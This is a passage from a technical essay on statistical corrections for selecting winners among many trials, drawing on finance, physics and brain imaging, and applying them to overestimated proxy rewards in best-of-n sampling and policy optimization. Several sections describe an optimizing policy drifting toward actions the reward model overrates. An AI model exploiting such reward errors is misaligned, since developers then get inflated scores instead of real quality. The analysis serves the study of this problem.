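Here γ is Euler's constant (0.577), e is 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability p. For N = 100 and V = 1, the formula gives 0.423 × 2.326 + 0.577 × 2.680 = 2.53. The exact value is 2.51, so the approximation is less than 1 per cent too high.

The deflated Sharpe ratio itself is a probability. For a strategy with a measured ratio SR over T days, it is

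Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) × SR²/4)],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Skewness and kurtosis describe how lopsided and how heavy-tailed the returns are. A strategy with normal returns and a Sharpe ratio of 0.1 per day over 1,001 days looks excellent on its own, since setting SR₀ to 0 gives 0.999. If it is the best of 100 independent trials, SR₀ is 0.08 and the deflated figure is 0.74.

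López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, treat a deflated ratio above 0.95 as significant at the 5 per cent level. This is far too strict for independent trials, because the formula uses the uncertainty of a single strategy chosen in advance, and the highest of 100 draws varies less than half as much. The best of 100 worthless strategies would have to reach about 4.18 standard deviations to pass, which happens in only about 0.15 per cent of such searches.

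The threshold can be very high when the record is short. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) evaluated strategies over 139 days after 545 trials, which gave an SR₀ of 0.26 per day. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, puts the highest true ratio to expect at around 0.16 per day. Tripling the number of trials to about 1,620 over the same record would raise SR₀ only to 0.29, so the length of the record matters much more here than an exact count of trials.

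### Choosing N when strategies resemble each other

An analyst first needs a complete record of what was tried. Researchers often leave discarded backtests out of their reports, and López de Prado and Lewis point out that nobody can then tell whether the winning strategy is a false discovery. Automated search makes the record easier to keep. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes and refines trading strategies while a ledger records every distinct evaluation. Both N and V come from the ledger.

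Many of the recorded strategies may be small variations on one idea, so López de Prado and Lewis group strategies whose returns are highly correlated and use the number of groups as N. Their algorithm tries many groupings and keeps the one in which strategies are closest to their own group relative to the nearest other group. It then rearranges the weaker groups if that improves them. It combines each group into one portfolio and calculates V from the variation among the portfolios' Sharpe ratios.

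López de Prado and Lewis tested the algorithm on artificial correlation matrices for 20 to 160 strategies, and it frequently recovered the number of groups they had built in. But the number of groups need not predict the highest Sharpe ratio, because strategies within a group still differ and an analyst can pick the luckiest of them. The example with 100 equally correlated scores has no separate groups, and treating the whole list as one strategy would give an expected maximum of 0 instead of 1.77.

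Other analysts use eigenvalues. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) applies them to the settings of the strategies searched, so that nearly identical settings do not count as separate trials. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) compares an effective number directly with the inflated maximum, using 500 simulated worthless strategies. When all the strategies were copies, the largest score in absolute value averaged 0.77, against a prediction of 0.75. When they were independent, it averaged 3.26, against 3.27. The eigenvalue formulas agree in both of these cases, so the results give little guidance on which formula to use when strategies are partly correlated.

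N and V also have to be chosen together so that they correct for correlation exactly once. For the 100 equally correlated scores, the variance measured across the list is about 0.5, because the shared part moves all the scores together without spreading them out. Using N = 100 with this variance gives 1.79, close to the true 1.77. Also reducing N to 16 would correct for the same correlation twice and give 1.27. Keeping N = 100 but calculating V from the theoretical error of one Sharpe ratio leaves the correlation uncorrected and gives 2.53.

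Even a correct expected maximum is the wrong amount to subtract if some strategies really are better than others. Pav simulated searches over 10, 100 and 1,000 strategies with two to eight years of returns. When true Sharpe ratios followed a normal distribution, subtracting the expected maximum made the winner's estimated ratio too low on average. Shrinking that estimate towards the average of all the strategies was nearly unbiased and had the smallest typical error. The ranking was less clear for other distributions. When true ratios took only two values, subtracting the expected maximum did somewhat better than shrinking.

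### One winner or a list of discoveries

The corrections for genetics described above limit the chance of any false positive. Another common approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results a researcher declares significant. If a geneticist selects 50 SNPs at a false discovery rate of 10 per cent, about five will be false positives on average. That may be acceptable if a laboratory can follow up all 50, and the looser standard lets the geneticist detect more real effects. If no effect is real, the two approaches are equivalent, because any discovery then makes the false share 100 per cent.

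The false discovery rate does not suit the choice of a single winner. López de Prado and Lewis argue against it in finance because investors usually see only the best strategy and cannot spread their money over all the discoveries. Best-of-n sampling is similar, since the user receives one response. A 10 per cent rate across a list doesn't mean that the top entry has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and the rate doesn't measure the size of the winner's reward error. The rate would be more useful to a developer who keeps several hundred high-scoring responses as training examples and can tolerate a few bad ones.

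### Scoring candidate responses

Suppose a reward model scores 100 candidate answers to one prompt. An eigenvalue formula would require the correlations between their reward errors. The correlations between proxy rewards are not enough, because good answers can get similar scores without sharing any error. Estimating a correlation also takes repeated observations. Geneticists get these from thousands of people and traders from hundreds of daily returns, but a single reward model makes only one error per answer.

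A developer could train ten reward models on different samples of human comparisons and measure how the answers' scores correlate across the models. But a correlation matrix from ten models has at most nine eigenvalues above zero, and each contributes less than 2 to Li and Ji's count, so the count would stay below 18 however varied the 100 answers were. The matrix also would not show errors common to all ten models.

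A permutation test requires labels to shuffle. For a reward model, the nearest equivalent is to randomly swap the preferred and rejected responses in the human comparisons, retrain the model, and record its highest score on the 100 answers. This would require retraining many times and would capture only the errors that come from random noise in the labels. If people consistently preferred long answers for their length alone, shuffling would remove that preference, and the highest scores would not reflect the resulting error.

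The deflated Sharpe ratio's formula for the expected maximum uses only the number of independent trials, N, and a variance, V. For a learned reward, V would have to be the variance of the reward errors. A trader can estimate the error of a Sharpe ratio from the daily returns used to calculate it, but a developer would have to compare some proxy rewards with gold rewards to estimate the reward errors.

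If the developer knew the variances and correlations of the errors, they would not need an effective number. Cinar and Viechtbauer describe a shortcut for genetics that avoids reshuffling people. It draws many sets of normal scores with the known correlations and records the most extreme result in each set. For the gene with 23 SNPs, this gave a corrected p-value of 0.052, equivalent to about 18 independent tests. The same simulation can give the expected maximum or the chance of exceeding any threshold. For 100 answers it would require 4,950 pairwise correlations, far too many to estimate separately from a few gold rewards. The developer could instead assume that the correlation between two errors depends only on how similar the answers are, and estimate that relationship from pairs of answers to many prompts.

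## A continuous action space with Gaussian-process reward error

If the correlation between two reward errors depends only on how similar the two actions are, a developer can apply the physicists' calculation to a policy. The simplest case is the robot arm that can stop at any angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Suppose the reward model's error, as a function of angle, is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of angles are jointly normal. Suppose also that the error has mean zero and standard deviation 1 at every angle.

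The only thing left to specify is the kernel, a function that gives the covariance between the errors at any two actions. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(d) = exp(−d² / (2ℓ²)),

where d is the distance between the actions and ℓ is the length scale. Errors one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. At two length scales the correlation is 0.14, and at three it is 0.01. If the arm's length scale is 0.9 degrees, its range is 100 length scales long, and the errors at 30 and 30.01 degrees have a correlation of 0.9999.

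### Rice's formula

Davies's bound requires the expected number of upcrossings of a level u. With a known kernel, this number follows from a short calculation. As in the particle search, the rate of upcrossings is the density of the curve's height at u multiplied by the average upward slope. The density is e^(−u²/2)/√(2π). The slope is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/ℓ, so its average is 1/(ℓ√(2π)) when downward slopes count as zero. Multiplying the two and adding up over an interval of length L gives

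expected upcrossings of u = L/(2πℓ) × e^(−u²/2).

This is Rice's formula. For the arm, L/ℓ is 100 and the expected number is 15.9 × e^(−u²/2). Adding the local p-value to this number gives Davies's upper bound on the chance that the error exceeds u at one or more angles.

| Level u | Local p-value | Expected upcrossings | Bound on global p-value | Trials factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.177 | 0.178 | 132 |
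| 4 | 0.0000317 | 0.00534 | 0.00537 | 170 |
| 5 | 0.000000287 | 0.0000593 | 0.0000596 | 208 |

At u = 3 the bound is a little too high, because some curves cross the level more than once. If crossings are independent, the true chance is about 0.163 and the trials factor is about 121. At the higher levels the difference is negligible.

The bound falls to 5 per cent at u = 3.40, the same threshold as for about 150 independent draws. Assuming again that crossings are independent, the highest error on the curve averages about 2.55, which is the expected maximum of only roughly 110 independent draws. This is the average overestimate if all angles are equally good and the policy finds the one with the highest proxy reward.

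If the gold reward also varies as a Gaussian process with the same kernel, the overestimate shrinks by the same formula as for separate responses. With equal variances for gold reward and error, the overestimate is 2.55/√2, or 1.80. If the error has a shorter length scale than the gold reward, a narrow peak is more likely to be an error than a broad peak of the same height. A developer who knew both kernels could then correct each peak according to its shape, which could change which action ranks first.

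Rice's formula uses only the kernel's curvature at distance zero, which determines how steep the curve typically is. Two kernels with the same curvature there give the same expected number of upcrossings, even if one has much stronger correlations at long distances. The length scale may also vary along the range, because the version of the formula that Grosso and colleagues give adds up the local steepness from one end to the other. They also describe a shortcut, due to Davies, that uses the total variation of a single curve, the sum of all its rises and falls, instead of the kernel. For the arm, the total variation would average about 80 standard deviations, which gives the same 15.9. But the shortcut requires a curve of pure error. A proxy reward also rises and falls with real quality, so its total variation would overstate the number of crossings.

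The formula fails if the curve is too jagged to have a slope, because the expected number of upcrossings is then infinite. It also requires a continuous range of actions, such as joint angles or drug doses. Written answers fit less well, because a developer would first have to define a distance between answers.

### Counting pieces and holes

A robot arm with several joints has an action space with several dimensions, so the errors form a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Upcrossings no longer make sense, because a surface doesn't cross a level at separate points. Mathematicians instead calculate the Euler characteristic of the excursion set, which is the set of all actions whose error exceeds u.

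In two dimensions the Euler characteristic is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes in them. In three dimensions, according to *Random field theory-based p-values* (2018), it is the number of pieces minus the number of handles (like that of a cup) plus the number of enclosed voids. In one dimension the excursion set is a collection of intervals, and the Euler characteristic is the number of intervals. Each interval begins at an upcrossing or at the left end of the range, so the expected Euler characteristic is the expected number of upcrossings plus the local p-value, which is Davies's bound.

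When the level u is high, the excursion set is nearly always empty and occasionally a single small blob without holes. Its Euler characteristic is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the expected Euler characteristic is close to the probability that the maximum exceeds u. The expected Euler characteristic has an exact formula at every level, whereas the expected number of pieces, which would approximate the probability equally well, has no general formula. Taylor, Takemura and Adler (2005), in *Validity of the expected Euler characteristic heuristic*, proved that for smooth Gaussian processes with zero mean and constant variance, the error of this approximation is exponentially smaller than any of the terms in the formula.

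The exact formula also allows extrapolation from low levels, as in the one-dimensional case. Vitells and Gross (2011), in *Estimating the significance of a signal in a multi-dimensional search*, did this for IceCube, a telescope at the South Pole that looks for sources of neutrinos in the sky. In two dimensions the formula has two unknown constants, so they needed the average Euler characteristic at two levels. They used 20 simulations without a source and the levels q = 0 and q = 1, where q is the squared significance. The averages were 33.5 and 94.6, which gives

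global p-value ≈ local p-value + e^(−q/2) × (33 + 123√q).

For a 5-sigma excess (q = 25), this is about 0.0024, or 4,200 times the local p-value. One of Vitells and Gross's simulated skies had a peak above 4 sigma even though it contained no source. According to the formula, between a sixth and a fifth of source-free skies have such a peak. They compared the formula with about 200,000 further simulations, and it agreed down to the smallest probabilities the simulations could measure.

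### A ten-dimensional cube

For a cube with d dimensions, sides of length L and a squared-exponential kernel, the formula needs no simulations. Qin and Lang (2023), in *Fast estimation of the look-elsewhere effect using Gaussian random fields*, give a version for any rectangular space. For the cube it becomes

expected Euler characteristic = local p-value + Σ C(d,k) × (L/ℓ)^k × (2π)^(−(k+1)/2) × H_{k−1}(u) × e^(−u²/2),

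where the sum runs over k from 1 to d, and C(d,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the d directions. The H are Hermite polynomials. They begin with H₀ = 1, H₁ = u and H₂ = u² − 1, and each later one follows from H_{k+1} = u × H_k − k × H_{k−1}. For d = 1 the whole expression reduces to Rice's formula plus the local p-value.

The leading term, k = d, comes from the interior of the cube. For ten dimensions and sides of 10 length scales, it is about 407,000 × H₉(u) × e^(−u²/2). At u = 8.3, H₉ is about 103 million and the exponential is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the leading term is 0.046. It equals 0.05 at u = 8.29.

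The remaining terms come from the faces and edges of the cube, where the error can reach its maximum even if its gradient is not zero. A cube with this many dimensions has a lot of boundary, so these terms add up. At u = 8.3 the nine-dimensional faces add 35 per cent to the leading term, the eight-dimensional ones add 5 per cent, and the rest add about half a per cent in total. This raises the total from 0.046 to 0.065 and the 5 per cent threshold from 8.29 to 8.34.

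A simpler estimate divides the cube into 10¹⁰ cells, each one length scale wide, and treats them as independent draws. This gives a threshold of 6.80, which is too low. This mistake matters much less when there are few dimensions.

| Dimensions | Number of cells | 5% threshold, independent cells | 5% threshold, continuous cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.57 | 2.66 |
| 2 | 100 | 3.28 | 3.53 |
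| 3 | 1,000 | 3.88 | 4.31 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 4.89 | 5.65 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 6.80 | 8.34 |

At the 8.34 threshold, the trials factor is about 1.3 × 10¹⁵, roughly 130,000 times the number of cells. It is larger because the policy can move to the exact peak within each cell, as in the toy particle search, but here in ten directions. Bayer and Seljak's ratio of volumes gives nearly the same number. A peak of height u has a width of about ℓ/u, so each side of the cube contributes a factor of u × L/(ℓ√(2π)). At u = 8.34 this factor is 33, and its tenth power is 1.7 × 10¹⁵.

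Trials factors this large do occur in practice. Qin and Lang studied a proposed dark-matter detector with 64 accelerometers that would look for the faint pull of a heavy particle passing through. Six numbers describe a track: the particle's speed, its time of entry, and two coordinates each for the points where it enters and leaves. For a global significance of 3 sigma, they estimated that a one-second search would have a threshold of 8.4 standard deviations and a trials factor of 10¹⁴. For a year-long search, the figures were 10.4 and 10²². These are order-of-magnitude estimates, since Qin and Lang replaced the irregular covariance of the tracks with a simple normal shape. The year-long search is about 30 million times longer, but its trials factor is about 100 million times larger because the factor also grows with the threshold.

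Even an enormous number of extra trials raises the largest error only moderately. The highest of 10¹⁰ independent errors averages about 6.4 standard deviations, and the highest error in the continuous cube averages about 8.0. For a reward model, an accurate estimate of the errors' standard deviation therefore usually matters more than an accurate count of trials. Getting the standard deviation wrong by a quarter has about the same effect as miscounting the trials by a factor of 100,000.

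### When the errors are larger in some places

A reward model is likely to make larger errors on actions unlike those in its training data, so constant variance is a doubtful assumption. *The expected Euler characteristic approximation to excursion probabilities* (Cheng, 2023) proves that the approximation remains accurate at high levels for smooth Gaussian processes whose variance is not constant. *Excursion Probability of Certain Non-centered Smooth Gaussian Random Fields* (Cheng, 2015) covers processes with a nonzero mean, as when a reward model systematically overrates one kind of action.

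A small region with large errors can account for most of the extreme errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 on a tenth of the arm's range and 1 elsewhere. In the high-variance region, an error of 5 is only 2.5 standard deviations, and the chance that the error exceeds 5 somewhere in that region is about 7 per cent. On the other nine-tenths of the range, the chance is about 0.005 per cent. Nearly all errors above 5 therefore occur in the high-variance region, and an optimizing policy will tend to move there. Dividing each error by its local standard deviation makes the variance constant, but the developer has to know the local standard deviation first.

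### Estimating the crossings from an ensemble

A developer does not know the kernel of the reward error in advance. When physicists don't know a kernel, they estimate it from simulations without a signal. Ananiev and Read do this in *Gaussian Process-based calculation of look-elsewhere trials factor* with a small set of designed datasets. Each dataset is the expected background with one data bin raised by one standard deviation. They calculate the significance at every mass in each dataset. For each pair of masses, they multiply the two significances in each dataset and add up the products to get the entry in the covariance matrix.

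Computing the covariance matrix for the toy model of Gross and Vitells took 155 datasets, and the resulting covariances differed from those of a million ordinary simulations by about one part in a hundred. Once the matrix is known, generating new curves takes very little computation. In another example, fitting simulated data produced about two curves a second on a laptop, while sampling from the Gaussian process produced ten million in 27 seconds.

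A reward model has no background to simulate, but a developer could instead use several reward models, as follows.

1. Train a number of reward models that differ only in ways that should not matter, such as the random starting weights and the sample of human comparisons. Alternatively, draw the models from a Bayesian posterior, which is a probability distribution over reward models given the comparisons.
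2. At each action on a fine grid, calculate the mean and the standard deviation of the models' scores. Subtract the mean from each model's score and divide by the standard deviation. Each model then supplies one curve of standardized deviations, which plays the part of a simulation without a signal.
3. Count the upcrossings of a low level u₀ and average over the models.
4. Multiply by e^(−(u² − u₀²)/2) to get the expected number of upcrossings of a high level u, and add the local p-value.

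A small ensemble requires counting upcrossings at a low level. Among ten numbers, none can lie more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from their mean, so ten models can never show a 3-sigma deviation. At a level of 0.7, each curve in the robot-arm example would have about 12 upcrossings, and ten models would supply about 124, enough to estimate the expected number to within roughly 9 per cent. An error of this size moves the 5 per cent threshold by less than 0.03 standard deviations.

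The grid has to be fine enough to detect the crossings. Ananiev and Read found that counts became too low once the spacing exceeded about a third of the correlation length. In ten dimensions, a grid with three points per length scale would need about 6 × 10¹⁴ points, so counting is infeasible. Qin and Lang's formula avoids counting because it requires only the kernel's curvature at distance zero, which equals the covariance of the slopes. A developer can calculate the slopes of a neural network's score directly, and could estimate their covariance by averaging their products over a few thousand random actions.

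Qin and Lang tested the formula on a two-dimensional search with a known template. The formula gave a 0.64 per cent chance of a peak above 4 sigma, against 0.63 per cent in 100,000 simulations. In a one-dimensional search with a less regular template, it gave 0.76 per cent, against 0.58 per cent in simulation. Extrapolation can also be inaccurate at high significance. For the toy model of Gross and Vitells, Ananiev and Read's trials factor differed there from the one found by direct simulation. They attribute the difference to particle counts not being exactly normal, and it disappeared in a model with normal noise.

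All these tests concern significance curves in physics, where the simulations contain the same noise as the real experiment. For a reward model, deviations from the ensemble mean stand in for the reward error, and they may be too small because they leave out any error that all the models share. If the real errors were twice as large as these deviations, with the same length scale, a threshold of 3.40 ensemble standard deviations would be only 1.70 real ones. The chance that the error exceeds the threshold at some angle would then be about 98 per cent instead of 5. Comparing the model's rewards with gold rewards could reveal this problem, but more accurate counting would not.

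### A confidence band that widens with the search

Machine learning already has an algorithm that adjusts for the number of places searched. GP-UCB, short for Gaussian process upper confidence bound, looks for the maximum of an unknown function that is expensive to measure. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the finding of the warmest spot in a building as an example, where every reading drains a sensor's battery. The algorithm models the function as a Gaussian process. In each round it calculates a mean and a standard deviation for every point, given the measurements so far, and then measures the point with the highest value of

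mean + √β × standard deviation.

For a finite set of N points, Srinivas and colleagues set

β = 2 ln(N t² π² / (6δ))

in round t. With this choice, the chance that the function ever leaves the band of √β standard deviations around the mean, at any point in any round, is at most δ. The proof is a Bonferroni argument. At a single point, the chance of leaving the band is at most e^(−β/2). Adding this up over N points accounts for the factor N. The factor t²π²/6 divides δ among the rounds, giving each round a share proportional to 1/t², and these shares add up to δ over infinitely many rounds.

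In one experiment, Srinivas and colleagues used 1,000 points between 0 and 1, a length scale of 0.2 and δ = 0.1. The band is then 4.4 standard deviations wide on each side in the first round and 6.9 in the thousandth. The algorithm worked better when they divided β by 5, which narrows the band to 2.0 and 3.1 standard deviations in those rounds.

The original band is wide partly because it counts 1,000 neighbouring points as separate trials, although the whole range is only five length scales long. Rice's formula would give the same guarantee in the first round with a band of 2.6. A plain Bonferroni correction with the exact normal tail would need 4.0, so most of the excess comes from ignoring the correlation. (This does not fully explain why a narrower band finds the maximum faster, since the search can succeed without the guarantee.)

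For a continuous space, Srinivas and colleagues use a grid that becomes finer each round, and a bound on the function's slope to limit how much it can change between grid points. The resulting β grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the width of the band grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions.

GP-UCB adds the band to the mean, which draws the search towards actions whose value is uncertain. This works because it measures the true function at each action it chooses. If the action was overrated, the measurement lowers the estimate there and at neighbouring actions. A policy that optimizes a fixed reward model gets no such correction, so the usual proposal is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean instead.

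### Two million analyses of resting brains

Brain imaging researchers have used the Euler characteristic since the 1990s and have tested it on a large scale with real noise. Functional magnetic resonance imaging records changes in blood oxygen in hundreds of thousands of small cubes, called voxels. To find the regions that respond to a task, researchers smooth each person's image, calculate a test statistic for every voxel, and correct for the search over the whole brain. Neighbouring voxels are highly correlated, so many software packages treat the image as a smooth Gaussian random field.

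Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested three of these packages on scans of 396 healthy people at rest. They pretended the people had performed a task at certain times, drew random groups of 20 or 40, and ran nearly two million analyses. Because there was no task, any significant result was a false positive, and a correct method should have produced a false positive in 5 per cent of the analyses.

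The false-positive rate was at or below 5 per cent for tests of peak height but as high as 60 per cent for tests of cluster size. A cluster test marks all the voxels above a moderate threshold, then checks whether any connected group of marked voxels is larger than chance would produce. The results were worst when the marking threshold was p = 0.01. The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), extended the test to three million analyses and reached the same conclusions.

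Cluster tests assume that correlation falls off with distance like a squared exponential and that smoothness is the same throughout the brain (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018, *Cluster failure revisited*). Real scans violate both assumptions. Their correlations have a much longer tail, so large connected regions rise together more often than the theory predicts. Tests of peak height can do without both assumptions. The height of a peak depends mainly on the correlation at very short distances, as in Rice's formula.

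Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that the results support random field theory, because its approximations hold only for high thresholds and the failures occurred at low ones. This argument has some merit, but it doesn't fully vindicate the cluster test. According to Nichols's NISOx blog post *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), the stricter threshold of p = 0.001 did much better, but its error rates were still almost always above 5 per cent. The post also corrects a sentence in the paper that seemed to cast doubt on 40,000 studies. Nichols roughly estimates that about 3,500 used the most problematic setting.

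This result is moderately encouraging for reward models, because the overestimate depends on the height of the largest error, which the theory handled well. Estimating the size of a region of overrated actions, perhaps to judge how easily a policy could reach it, would be closer to the cluster test, which the theory handled less well. A single reward model's errors at different actions also need not be normally distributed. In the brain scans, each statistic combined data from at least 20 people, which tends to make its distribution normal, and Eklund and colleagues confirmed that the values in most of the packages closely matched the theoretical distribution.

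### A policy that tries only a few actions

The peak-height tests were often too strict, with false-positive rates well below 5 per cent. Telschow and Davenport (2023), in *Precise FWER Control for Gaussian Related Fields*, attribute this mainly to the fact that the theory gives the distribution of the highest value anywhere in a continuous brain, while the software searches only the centres of the voxels. The highest value on this grid is never above the continuous maximum and is usually below it, because the true peak lies between grid points. To correct this, they treat the smoothed image as a continuous function and search between the voxels as well.

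The mismatch can be far larger with a policy. Suppose best-of-n draws 1,000 random actions from the ten-dimensional cube. Two random actions are typically about 13 length scales apart, so their errors are nearly independent, and the highest of these errors averages 3.24 standard deviations. The highest error in the whole cube averages about 8.0 standard deviations, and random sampling would need around 10¹⁵ actions to find one that large. The number of trials for this policy is 1,000, and a correction based on the cube's volume would be much too severe.

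The single-joint arm shows the opposite case. With 1,000 random angles, the average gap between angles is a tenth of a length scale, and the policy finds nearly the highest point of the curve. The largest error averages about 2.5 standard deviations, as it does for the continuous range, compared with 3.24 for 1,000 independent draws. With only 10 random angles, the errors are almost independent again, and the largest averages about 1.5 standard deviations. Both the number of actions tried and the size of the space therefore limit the expected maximum, and the lower limit determines it.

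Neither limit fits a policy that uses the slope of the proxy reward to climb from one action to a better one. Starting from 1,000 random actions in the cube, it would reach higher errors than 1,000 random draws, because it moves each action towards a nearby peak, but it would still miss most of the peaks. Reinforcement learning on a language model also improves responses step by step, and its number of trials lies somewhere between the number of responses sampled and the number of trials in the whole space. The Gaussian-process calculation gives the upper end of that range but doesn't predict how close a particular training run will get to it.

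## Subtracting standard deviations from uncertain rewards

A policy that cannot check its choices against the gold reward can still penalize uncertain ones by subtracting some number of standard deviations from each predicted reward, then choosing the action with the highest result. Roger Dearnaley's forum post *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning* (2024) proposed using the look-elsewhere correction to set that number. The post concerns AI systems that consider many hypotheses about the world but can only approximate ideal Bayesian calculations. Such a system's probabilities are themselves uncertain, which Dearnaley calls Knightian uncertainty, so its estimates of how good each option is contain errors. The system should subtract more standard deviations when it compares more options.

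### How many standard deviations

Dearnaley's first example has 40 options whose errors are independent and normal, with the same standard deviation. About 5 per cent of normal draws, or two in 40, lie at least two standard deviations from the mean, and on average one of those two is too high. He therefore subtracts two standard deviations, which is about right, since the expected maximum of 40 draws is 2.16 standard deviations above the mean.

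For 200,000 options, Dearnaley subtracts five standard deviations because he expects about two errors to be that large. The expected number, counting both directions, is actually 0.11; about two errors would exceed 4.4 standard deviations. The expected maximum of 200,000 draws is about 4.5 standard deviations, and it reaches 5 only at about two million draws. The mistake does little harm because it makes the penalty only about a tenth too large. As Dearnaley points out, the penalty grows so slowly with the number of options that a rough estimate of that number is enough.

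Many options are too far behind the leader to compete, so Dearnaley excludes them from the count. He draws an error bar around each estimate, as wide as the current penalty, and counts the options whose bars overlap with the leader's. The smaller count gives a smaller penalty and shorter bars, and he repeats the process until the count settles. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, whose true quality has a standard deviation of 3 and whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the count typically falls to 117, then 53, then 35, and settles near 20. The penalty falls from 3.24 to 1.87. The true overestimate is 1.02, so recounting removes over half of the excess correction. Some excess remains because the penalty is calculated as if the last 20 responses were equally good, when the leader is usually ahead partly because it is better.

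Dearnaley also argues that a continuous range of options contains a finite effective number of draws, and the Gaussian-process calculation confirms this for smooth errors. But that number can exceed the number of independent errors in the system's hypotheses, which he says is impossible. Suppose ten hypotheses have independent standard normal errors, and each option's error is a weighted combination of the ten with a variance of 1. If every such combination is available, the highest error averages 3.08. That is the expected maximum of nearly 600 independent draws, while the expected maximum of ten is 1.54.

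The post reports no experiments. When a commenter suggested running some, the reply was that correcting for the look-elsewhere effect is standard practice in particle physics. But physicists use the correction to judge whether a peak is real, and it does not help them choose between peaks of equal width.

### When the penalty changes the choice

If every option is equally uncertain, the penalty changes the forecast for the winner but not which option wins. Shrinking by a common factor has the same effect. Leaving the choice unchanged may be no loss to someone who cares only about choosing well. In the *Valuing Winners* simulations, where all treatments had equally variable outcomes, the uncorrected averages did best at minimizing regret, the value lost by not choosing the truly best treatment.

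The penalty can change the choice only when some options are more uncertain than others. Suppose option A has an estimated value of 1.0 and an error with standard deviation 0.1, while option B has an estimated value of 1.6 and an error with standard deviation 0.5. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so the choice changes from B to A.

The older remedy is to shrink the estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decision-makers who rank investments by estimated value and are then disappointed by the one they chose. With three equally good options, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. It is smaller when the options' true values differ. If those values are one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper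 gave 0.22. In their 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler attributed that figure to a simulation error.

Smith and Winkler recommend specifying a prior distribution for the true values and a distribution for the errors. Bayes' rule then gives each option a posterior mean, which is its average true value given the estimates, and the decision-maker chooses the option with the highest one. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior mean is the estimate divided by one plus the error variance. Uncertain estimates therefore shrink more than precise ones, but in this example B still has the highest posterior mean.

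| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Estimate minus two standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Posterior mean | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| Chance that the true value is below 0.7 | 0.2% | 9.7% |

Shrinkage is right if the goal is the highest average value and the prior and error sizes are correct. B is then worth 0.29 more than A on average and is better about 74 per cent of the time. If losses matter more than equal gains, subtraction is right instead. For example, someone who would be ruined by a value below 0.7 should choose A.

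Subtraction also gives some protection against wrong assumptions. Shrinkage would choose A too if the standard deviation of B's error were really above 0.78 instead of 0.5, or if the prior variance were below 0.39 instead of 1.

If the penalty depends on the number of options, adding options can, oddly, change the choice from B to A, even when nobody has learned anything new about either. A overtakes B once the penalty exceeds 1.5 standard deviations, which lies between the expected maximum of nine draws and that of ten. With only A and B available, the penalty is 0.56 standard deviations and B wins. With eight more options, A can win, even if none of the eight does. Under an independent prior for each option, shrinkage would still choose B.

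### The Bayesian argument against counting

A Bayesian can argue that a trials correction is unnecessary. The raw estimates are unbiased in the sense that, for a given true value, the errors average to zero. But the decision-maker knows the estimates, not the true values. Given the estimates, the fact that an option won adds no information, as in the earlier normal model of reward errors. The winner's true value will on average equal its posterior mean, however many options there were. Subtracting a look-elsewhere penalty from that mean would make the forecast too low.

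But this guarantee requires the right prior and the right error distribution. Suppose 1,000 responses have an error variance of 1, and a developer assumes that their true quality also has a variance of 1 when it is really 0.25. The developer then halves the winner's excess score instead of dividing it by five. On average, the developer forecasts that the winner's true quality is 1.81 above the mean when it is only 0.72 above, an overestimate of 1.09. The overestimate would be 0.52 with 10 responses and 1.63 with a million, so the number of trials matters again when the prior is wrong.

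The developer can partly fix this by estimating the prior from the scores, as Hu and Tang did. In the example, subtracting the error variance of 1 from the scores' variance of 1.25 leaves the correct 0.25. Andrew Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, describes a related problem in which someone makes many two-way choices and wants to know their average payoff. Each choice favours the option with the luckier estimate, so averaging over many choices doesn't remove the bias. The same is true of a reward model's average score over many prompts. Gelman and two colleagues tried two remedies in 2007, including hierarchical Bayes, which estimates the prior and the true values together. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) uses a more flexible prior that lets the amount of shrinkage differ between experiments.

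Estimating the prior is unreliable when there are few options. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum summary of Smith and Winkler's paper, gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, which has a standard deviation of about 8. The highest of the nine labels is 60. Subtracting the expected maximum of nine errors, about 12 coins, reduces 60 to 48, so the correction selects the right box, the one labeled 50.

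The result of shrinkage depends on how one estimates the prior. The nine labels have a variance of 71.5, of which the dice account for 66.5. If one takes the remaining 5 as the variance of the true contents, the label of 60 shrinks to 49 and the exact box ranks highest. The James–Stein estimator, a standard method that shrinks less in this case, gives 52, so the wrong box ranks highest.

Counting trials can also miss a bias that shrinkage with the right prior would correct. Dearnaley holds that uncertainty about one's own probabilities makes no difference when there is only one bet to accept or reject. Hu and Tang consider a single proposed change to an AI system that would do harm of size e. The developer measures its effect with a normal error of standard deviation e and accepts the change only if the measured effect is positive. When the change is accepted, the measurement is too high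 by 1.53e on average, even though there was only one candidate.

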